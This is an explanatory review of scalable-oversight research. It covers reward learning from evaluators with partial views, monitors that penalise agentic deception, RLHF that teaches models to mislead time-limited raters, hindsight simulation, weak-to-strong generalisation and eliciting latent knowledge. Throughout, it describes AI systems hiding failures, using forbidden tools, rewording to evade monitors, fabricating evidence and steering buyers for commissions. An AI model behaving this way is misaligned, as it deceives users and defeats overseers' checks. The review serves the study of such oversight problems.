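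In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, a reward function that gives 20 to success with errors suppressed and 0 to success with errors logged fits the feedback as well as one that gives 10 to both.

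The comparisons also don't determine the value of a hidden failure. When *h* is one half, the learner could swap the values of stopping and of hiding a failure without contradicting any comparison. An empty log is ambiguous in the same way as a driver-only log, since the assistant may have done nothing or hidden a failed attempt to install CUDA without the driver. But Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the evaluator is equally suspicious of both logs, so the empty log adds no information. If the evaluator were more suspicious of one than the other, the learner could use the two averages to resolve this part of the ambiguity.

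### Three right policies out of four

Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator whose choice probabilities the learner knew exactly. They compared ordinary RLHF with a version that includes **B** in the formula for the evaluator's choices. Each version ran ten times per setting and always reached the same policy:

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models beliefs | Reward lost by ordinary RLHF |
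|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, *h* = 0.5 | suppresses errors | suppresses errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% success, *h* = 0.9 | tries and logs errors | stops after the driver (best) | 3.5 |
| NumPy, 50% success, *d* = 0.9 | stops after Python | uses the default setting (best) | 2 |
| NumPy, 50% success, *d* = 0.1 | uses the verbose setting | uses the default setting (best) | 0.5 |

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four settings. The two NumPy results follow from the theorem, because the feedback there leaves no ambiguity. In both CUDA settings, the feedback is ambiguous even when the evaluator's beliefs are known. In the first, the learner found a reward function that fits the feedback but still favours suppressing errors. In the second, the method succeeded, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

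A real learner would know those beliefs only roughly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most

$$\rho\,\|G\|\,XY\,(12XY^2+1).$$

Here ‖*G*‖ is the size of the true return function, *Y* measures how strongly **B** acts on the returns that rewards can produce, and *X* is large when quite different returns lead to nearly the same feedback. If *X* and *Y* are both 1, an error of 0.01 in the beliefs changes the returns by at most 13 per cent of their size. If *X* is 100, ρ must be about one in a million for a similar guarantee.

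A modest error in *d* can matter even in the NumPy example. When the true *d* is 0.1, the Python-only log looks worth 1.5. A learner that estimates *d* at 0.2 infers that a silent success is worth 3.5 instead of 6, and returns to the verbose setting. Any estimate above 0.125 causes the same switch.

Someone would also have to write down the matrix, and it can differ between evaluators. Lang and colleagues point out that people don't form beliefs about everything in a complex environment, and suggest modelling what people expect of the features they care about.

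### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025) developed this suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe each course of events by a list of *feature strengths*, such as how many packages now work and how many errors the assistant concealed. The true return is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes the feature. The evaluator, however, applies the same weights to the strengths they believe are present.

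One example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes appeared to hold the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and the evaluators approved. A learning algorithm that has information about what the evaluators believed can attribute their approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp.

There are far fewer unknowns if the evaluator's values depend on a few features rather than on each command sequence separately. If an assistant chooses one of ten commands 20 times in a row, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, but the evaluator may care about only a few features. Suppose they care about the number of working packages and the number of concealed errors. One log leads them to expect two working packages and no concealed errors. A second leads them to expect one working package and no concealed errors, and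 a third leads them to expect one working package and, on average, half a concealed error. The values they give these three logs determine the weights on both features. Without the third log, the weight on concealed errors would stay unknown, because the evaluator expects none in the other two cases.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever scaling and adding the evaluator's beliefs can produce every combination of features possible in the environment. The model also applies to people who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads an entire proof and wrongly believes that the feature "correct" is present.

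Nobody has a list of the features that people actually use, so Lang and Forré allow a substitute for the true model. A model *covers* the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one can. They prove that a complete covering model can replace the true model when inferring returns. To get one, they propose adapting the internal features of a large pretrained AI model, provided that a linear formula can translate those features into the evaluator's in a way that also fits the evaluator's beliefs. They present this as a preliminary idea for others to test. A richer list of features makes it easier to cover the true model, but makes completeness harder to achieve because the feedback has to determine more weights.

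### A monitor that reads the whole record

A designer who can't model what the evaluator believes can have another system examine what they missed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second language model to do this. The agent first carries out a task and earns a reward $R_{\text{obs}}$ based on what the evaluator saw. The monitor then reads the complete record, including the agent's use of tools, and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, checks this report against the record. Its score *V* is *c* for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and −*c* for anything else, including a missed deception. Training rewards the monitor with *V* and the agent with

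$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V.$$

In the first CUDA example, let *c* be 1 and suppose that the monitor can prove a deception whenever the assistant hid a failure, which happens half the time. The expected penalty is then λ/2. Suppressing errors looked better than logging them by 1, so any λ above 2 removes the advantage. Li and colleagues' theorem is stricter. It requires the expected penalty to exceed the whole increase in evaluation error, which is 1.5 here, so λ must exceed 3. If every deceptive policy meets this condition, the verifier is perfect, and at least one of the truly best policies is honest, then no equilibrium of the game includes deception.

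The verifier can make some mistakes. A correct report deserves a score at least *c* higher than an incorrect one, so correct reports still score higher on average if the verifier's average score for any given report is off by less than *c*/2. If the condition on the penalty is strengthened to account for these errors, every equilibrium is still free of deception.

Neither theorem covers overjustification. When CUDA is unlikely to install, an assistant that tries anyway and logs the error has deceived nobody, so an accurate monitor has nothing to report. The assistant still gets −2.5 on average instead of 1.

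Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In a role-play, the agent had a hidden motive or had made a mistake, and a user asked about it. In SearchQA, it answered questions and had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. In WebShop, it bought products and could use two forbidden shortcuts. Ordinary training on task reward had already taught the agents to deceive before the monitors were introduced. The results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B, were:

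| Training | Deception in role-play | Success without forbidden tool, SearchQA | Forbidden tool use, SearchQA | Success without shortcuts, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 37.0% | 76.6% |
| Their method without training the monitor | 96.6% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% |
| Their full method | 7.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 85.9% |
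| Full method with a smaller monitor | 5.6% | 47.8% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

The fixed monitors caught simple deception early in training, but the agents then found wordings that got past them. One agent, which earned secret commissions on expensive brands, learned to recommend those brands by claiming they were higher quality. When such an answer went unpunished, training reinforced it. A monitor that kept learning could adapt to the new wordings.

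The average improvements are partly due to the alternatives performing poorly on smaller agents. In the role-play, the full method reduced deception by an average of 26 percentage points more than the strongest alternative across three agents. The lead was 54 points for Gemma-3-4B but only 11 for Qwen3-8B. In WebShop, the lead averaged about 40 points but was 5 for Qwen3-8B. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged deception in the role-play and agreed with human annotators on 93.3 per cent of 480 samples.

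The results also depend heavily on the verifier. It first checks that the passages the monitor quotes occur in the record, then reasons about whether they support the accusation. It accepted about half of all false accusations without the quotation check, and rejected 87 per cent of valid ones without the reasoning step. In both cases the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. With both steps, Qwen3-8B as verifier rejected about 9 per cent of valid accusations and accepted about 2 per cent of false ones. Li and colleagues find such error rates low enough to meet the theorem's *c*/2 limit. But that limit applies to the worst single report, and a verifier could have a low average error rate while always getting a few reports wrong.

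In all three tasks, the record contained clear evidence. The role-play history described the hidden motive or mistake, and each use of a forbidden tool left an entry. A monitor would have a much harder job with a long proof that contains one subtle error, because it might not recognise the error even with a complete record.

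## People judging answers they cannot check

Human raters often have all the evidence, as Li and colleagues' monitors did, but only a few minutes to review it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on their feedback makes it right more often or only makes its errors harder to catch.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

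In the first task, from QuALITY, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, APPS, the model wrote a Python program. Raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the right verdicts because several people had settled the reading questions without a time limit, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

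Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers in the reading task, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They saw 250 questions per task, didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts.

These raters did not supply the training reward. For reading, one reward model was trained on earlier human ratings of such arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models. For programming, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between one rater and another (0.63). True correctness had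 a lower correlation with the raters' verdicts (0.49).

| Training reward | Rise in answers approved | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier ratings of such arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

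The models' own accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The raters took no less care with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the trained and untrained models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Both reading models invented evidence, such as statistics, but the trained one's was more convincing. The trained model's programs were more tangled, so raters gave up on reading them and relied on tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but its code was clear enough for the rater to find the error.

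In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and the number of wrong answers that raters accepted increased far less, so the problem was the reward rather than the training method. A probe that reads a model's internal activations can recognise flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the models trained with the original reward.

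### A reward model that never saw the story

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that neither reward model received the story, so each scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The model being trained received only the opening of the story. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened stories contained too little information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

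They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real people can't check a long article for every answer they rate. They also pointed out that common training software cuts texts short too. A reader objected that their paper had presented its set-up as ordinary practice without mentioning these choices.

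The objection seems fair. A reward model without access to the story has to give a true argument and an equally plausible false one the same score, much as Lang and colleagues' evaluator had to value identical logs equally. Training could then improve little except how convincing the arguments were. The reading experiment therefore shows what can happen when the evaluator lacks the decisive evidence, but we can learn little from it about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

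However, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study for the corrected run. Their model still gave wrong answers 28 per cent of the time, and raters with three minutes might have accepted most of them.

The programming result holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. However, the result is based on only ten raters, and the statistical test across them only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.049). Both experiments also used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. Li and colleagues' newer agents also learned to get past fixed monitors, but those monitors were language models, not people.

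### Ratings that come too early

More time would not have helped a rater whose verdict depends on something that hasn't happened yet. A shopper can rate a conversation with a sales chatbot straight away, but will find out only later whether the television is any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that such a rating is a forecast, and that the chatbot supplies much of the information behind it. If *U*(*s*) is the benefit to the user when the true state of affairs is *s*, the two kinds of rating aim at

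$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

where *b* is what the user believes after the conversation and *P* is a simulator's estimate, made without reading the conversation. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the user if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A user who thinks the two equally likely values it at 0. If the chatbot falsely assures them that it has 8K and their confidence rises to 95 per cent, they value it at 0.9 and rate the chatbot accordingly. The simulator's estimate stays where it was. The conversation can affect the later rating only by changing what the user does.

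Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main test, a chatbot was given the features of three products, and a user with one requirement had to ask about them. The user bought a product or nothing, a simulator reported whether the purchase met the requirement, and a rater compared two such conversations. Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, played the user, the simulator and the rater. The researchers scored real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, buying a suitable product for $1,800 when the cheapest was $1,500 scored 0.83.

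With a chatbot based on Llama 2, the results were:

| When the rater gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulated outcome from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Two hundred people then tried chatbots based on Llama 3, half of them with each kind of training:

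| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they did not show which chatbot was better. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored below 0, the score for buying nothing, so on average it left people worse off than if they had kept their money. Hindsight training also helped on tasks outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the hindsight model scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

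These people tested the finished chatbots, but a language model gave the training feedback, so the study doesn't show how well hindsight works when people give the ratings. Also, only buyers in the human study learned anything new, so a person whom a chatbot wrongly talked out of a good purchase would stay as satisfied as before.

Some consequences take a long time to arrive, and a simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that, if the simulated events are accurate, stopping after *N* steps changes the apparent difference between two courses of action by at most

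$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and the bracket holds the range of possible rewards per step. With a γ of 0.9 and a range of 1, that is about 3.1 after ten steps, out of a possible 10, and less than 0.05 after fifty.

### If the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is much less harmful than a misled user, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user and the chatbot gains nothing by making them worse. The results for the weaker simulator in the first table support this. That simulator was the chatbot's own underlying model, and real benefit was still positive even though it predicted outcomes less accurately.

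But a chatbot can gain reward from a simulator's error without making the error larger. Suppose refrigerator A would be worth 0.6 to the user and refrigerator B −1, but the simulator mistakenly values B at 0.8. Praising B does not change that estimate, but training still rewards the chatbot more when the user buys B, so it learns to steer users toward B. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for creating false expectations but not the reward for finding choices that the simulator overrates. The experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem because the simulator only had to check whether a product met a stated requirement. A simulator for medical or financial advice would have to predict years of someone's life, and Liang and colleagues accept that multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

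The agent can also regain its influence if the designer doesn't choose the simulator's inputs carefully. If they include the transcript, and the agent claimed there that the television has 8K, the television in the simulated living room may have 8K even if the real one doesn't. The same could happen with a software assistant if the simulation starts from the assistant's own report of its changes. Using one network as both agent and simulator is also risky if training continues to alter it, because changes to the agent then change the simulated outcomes too.

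### Close calls and hidden differences

Raters can also overlook what is in plain view. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, extends the usual model of a noisily rational person to cover this. A rater picks the first of two answers with probability

$$\sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before and Δ is how much better the first answer is on careful reflection. The factor β, which earlier stood for a person's general reliability, now varies from one comparison to the next with how easily the rater can see the difference. The term η is a lean towards one answer for other reasons, such as its length or confident tone. A few numbers show what follows:

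| Comparison | Δ | β | η | Raters who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers of nearly equal quality, easy to judge | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| One answer has a serious but hidden error | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 55% |
| The same, and the faulty answer reads more fluently | 4 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 43% |

Xing says the first comparison is hard because the answers are close in quality, while the second is hard because the difference is hidden. A standard reward model infers a difference of 0.2 in both cases, although the true difference is 20 times as large in the second, and in the third case it prefers the faulty answer. Xing proves that reward, attention and lean generally cannot be separated using such choices alone, so this is an identification problem. Even without lean, the number of votes needed to learn which answer is better is proportional to 1/(β²Δ²), so cutting β from 1 to 0.05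 multiplies it by 400.

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters get every single comparison right. Let answers A, B and C be worth 2, 1 and 0, and let 1,000 people judge each pair:

| Pair | True difference | β | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 525 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 622 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 525 |

A wins 1,050 votes in total, and B wins 1,097 (475 against A and 622 against C). When every pair is compared equally often, the standard fit ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first. B benefits because comparing it with C made C's faults easy to see.

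If each answer had a single score, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log-odds of A over C. In this example, the first two add up to 0.6, but the third is 0.1. Xing found such mismatches in Chatbot Arena votes, larger than chance would explain. Limited attention could have caused them, but so could differences in voters' tastes or questions. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from votes of this kind.

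Xing's model treats the rater's attention as given, but the programs written by the trained agent in the APPS experiment suggest that an agent can change it. Tangled code makes a real difference harder to see, which lowers β, and an invented statistic in the reading task shifts η towards the wrong answer. A learner that receives only the votes would record both as improvements.

Other evidence can help distinguish a close call from a hidden difference. In a second dataset, where people compared what they saw on a screen, response times gave information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not. Designers can also try to raise β by giving raters more time or better tools. Xing argues that choosing questions more cleverly is no substitute if it does not change the raters' attention.

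### When a computer can check the answer

Mathematics now has examples of both kinds of outcome. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These checks don't depend on a reader's patience, and fluent writing can't make a false step pass. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the checks cover about 42 per cent of the main results and establish their logical consistency, but not whether they are new or important. OpenAI said that results without a formal version could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised another 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) traces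 all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other papers used. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Until someone formalises the others, an expert with enough time to find a wrong sign needs to check them, and the raters in these experiments had no such expert.

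## Generalising from cases the supervisor can judge

People need to give feedback only on cases they can judge if the learner extends that feedback correctly to the rest. For example, a maths teacher who can't check a research paper can still mark school algebra. A model that learned from those marks what makes a proof correct could apply the same standard to the paper. Several experiments suggest that this kind of generalisation can work.

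### Small models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can't yet watch people supervise a model far more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, used a small language model in place of the person. They trained it on correct answers to half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

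$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is an accuracy on test questions. A student that merely copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have done with correct labels scores 1. In an image-recognition test, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent and the ceiling model 74.9 per cent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 41.5 per cent of the gap.

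The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | a term that rewards confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
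| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap was small | training a chain of ever larger models, each on the labels of the one before |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra practice on the text of the conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

The weakest results came from the task closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

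A positive PGR doesn't show that the labels helped. Suppose the supervisor gets 40 per cent right, and the large model gets 60 per cent before training on the supervisor's labels and 55 per cent after. If the ceiling is 80 per cent, the PGR is 37.5 per cent, even though the training made the large model worse. Similarly, in chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without the training.

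### Mistakes the student cannot copy

A student can do better than its labels if it can't easily reproduce their mistakes. Suppose 30 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, and the student treats 25 questions as one kind with the same right answer. The majority of the 25 labels is then right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the supervisor gets every question of one kind wrong, the student learns the mistake.

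Burns and colleagues tested how well a student learns from errors it can reproduce and from random errors. In one experiment, they gave the supervisor a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and the student hardly improved on them. In the other, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and the student was far more accurate than its labels.

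*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student model can beat its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. In a simple version with squared errors, every answer pattern the student can produce is a point on a flat sheet. The truth is also on the sheet, and the teacher is somewhere above it. The student settles at the point nearest the teacher. If the teacher's squared distance is 25 from the truth and 16 from the student, then by Pythagoras's theorem the student's squared distance from the truth is 9. If the student could copy the teacher exactly, the teacher would also be on the sheet, and the student would gain nothing.

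Extra feedback can therefore do harm. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited labels should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. On the chatbot task, when the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. According to the 2025 paper, training for too long should also be avoided, and the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit what the strong one can achieve.

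The confidence term in the table counters copying by mixing the student's own answer into the label. For the largest students, this answer eventually had a weight of 0.75. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student firmly favours "yes", the new target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes towards the student's answer. This helps when the student is right, but it strengthens confident mistakes just as much.

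Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But nobody had trained these students to predict a small model's answers. Language models do learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues accept that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

### From easy questions to hard ones

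A designer can leave hard questions out of training instead of accepting wrong labels on them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compares models that learned from easy examples with models that learned from hard ones, testing both on hard questions. The baseline is the same model without any examples, which avoids the difficulty with PGR. If the baseline model gets 50 per cent right, and easy examples raise this to 58 per cent and hard ones to 60, then easy examples recover 80 per cent of the gap.

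Training on easy examples usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap on school science, university science, arithmetic and general knowledge, sometimes with as few as ten examples. The share recovered fell when the easy and hard questions were further apart in difficulty. On university science questions, examples from the eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) recovered 74 per cent of the gap, and examples from the third grade (ages 8 to 9) recovered 57 per cent. When a tenth of the easy labels and a fifth of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy examples gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard ones.

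Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator this way in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, reasoning that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The evaluator learned to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems from the lowest three of five difficulty levels, then scored solutions to problems from all five. Suppose six attempts at a hard problem give the answer 12 and four give 15. A simple vote picks 12. If the evaluator gives the first six attempts 0.2 each and the other four 0.7 each, a vote weighted by those scores picks 15, by 2.8 to 1.2.

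A 34-billion-parameter model used the evaluator's scores to choose among 1,024 attempts per problem and solved 52.5 per cent of a 500-problem test. Models of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, solved at most 46.0 per cent by taking the most common of 256 answers. The test included easy problems, but the evaluator helped most on the hard ones. Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator as a reward for further training, and found that this could beat training on correct solutions from all five difficulty levels.

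The results on chess were less encouraging. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles, the models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

These models are now old, and current ones would find most of the questions easy. Work from 2025 has tested new conditions rather than increasing scale. *Contrastive Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used supervisors of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that its method gained more when supervisor and student were closer in size. This fits the chess results and suggests keeping each step from supervisor to student small. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier to estimate whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. Although trained only on school science questions, the classifier worked to some degree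 on other subjects and difficulty levels. If such estimates were reliable, a designer could tell when a model was generalising from its feedback and when it was guessing.

### What pretraining supplies

The usual explanation for these successes is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text before anyone gives it feedback. Distinguishing valid steps from invalid ones helps a model predict mathematical writing, on hard problems as well as easy ones. Training on a few labels then only has to pick out a distinction the model already draws. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out existing knowledge rather than teach new skills, and that this knowledge may include a general representation of truth that does not depend on difficulty. Researchers are still studying pretraining's role, as in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*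 (2026).

Pretraining may also inflate the results. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had already seen the test questions and answers. Knowledge that no one has written down may also be harder to elicit than school science. The image-recognition test offers some reassurance, because the student had learned from pictures without labels and still recovered 41.5 per cent of the gap.

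But this approach still assumes that the learner will generalise correctly from easy cases to hard ones, just as the designer assumed that people who open their windows would also enjoy being away. Correct labels on easy cases are consistent with any rule that gets those cases right, including rules that fail on all the others. In the experiments, the researchers could check which rule the model had learned only because they had the answers to the hard questions.

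### The vault and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case in which the wrong rule fits every correct label. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecasts, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a perfect copy.

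Suppose a thief will swap the diamond for a copy, and the predictor uses this to forecast correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Its calculations must then include information about the theft. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call such information *latent knowledge*. They propose adding a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes they fully understand, hoping that it will also answer correctly about scenes they don't.

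Two reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe:

| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
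| Quiet night | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thief leaves an empty pedestal | no | no | no | no |
| Thief hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera | no | no | no | no |
| Thief leaves a perfect copy | no | no | yes | none that people can be sure of |

Adding more scenes like the first three would never distinguish the two, just as no comparison could distinguish the return functions in the ambiguity Lang and colleagues describe. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the system again has reason to prefer actions that fool people.

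Mistaken labels would make matters worse. Suppose a learner starts with even odds between the two reporters and assumes that 1 per cent of labels are random slips. When people are right, both reporters give the label a probability of 99 per cent. When people make a predictable mistake, the simulator still gives their label 99 per cent, but the translator gives it only 1 per cent. After three such mistakes, the learner favours the simulator by about 970,000 to 1.

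Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it isn't obvious whether a learner would find the translator or the simulator, though they consider it plausible that translation is the most natural way to answer. They look for the worst case, so they reject a remedy if there is one coherent story in which it fails. A remedy rejected on these grounds might still work in practice.

### Asking the person who set the trap

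One remedy is to get correct labels for scenes that would fool an observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive other people, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator labels the scene as tampered with, which matches the translator's answer but not that of a reporter that imitates the observer.

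A third kind of reporter would also fit the operator's labels. Like the simulator, it reasons with human concepts, but it does so more thoroughly than any one person and checks all hundred weaknesses. It answers correctly whenever the deception relies on something people understand, which includes every deception an operator could set up. But if the AI system corrupted the camera's memory through an undiscovered effect in its transistors, this reporter would find nothing wrong, while the translator would still report the theft.

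Other AI systems could help the operator learn more science and so set better traps. Christiano, Cotra and Xu answer that the predictor may learn some facts from its data far more efficiently than any process could explain them to people. The operator could then label more cases correctly with help, but the labels would never cover everything the predictor has learned.

### Preferring the simpler reporter

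The other approach is to try to steer training towards the translator, even though both reporters fit the labels. The simulator has to model how a person reasons about the whole scene, while the translator only has to find a few concepts, such as the diamond's position, in the predictor. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator.

In the counterexample, the translator's penalty depends on the predictor and can grow with it, while the simulator's depends on people, who stay the same. Suppose the simulator's penalty is always 1,000. If the predictor keeps track of objects in a room, the translator's penalty might be 300, and training favours the translator. If a later predictor works with atoms, or with concepts that have no human counterpart, the translator's penalty might be 3,000, and training favours the simulator. A designer who had tested the method on the earlier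 predictor would have seen it succeed.

A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it is more promising. The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to work through the scene from scratch. The three researchers could not rule out that some well-chosen set of training scenes would make the translator reliably faster than the simulator.

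### Tests with built-in tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets on which researchers can score solutions to this problem. Each dataset pairs texts with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted part, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted part, they may all be "yes" even though the outcome did not occur, and the learner is never given the truth. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves instead of training an AI system to tamper.

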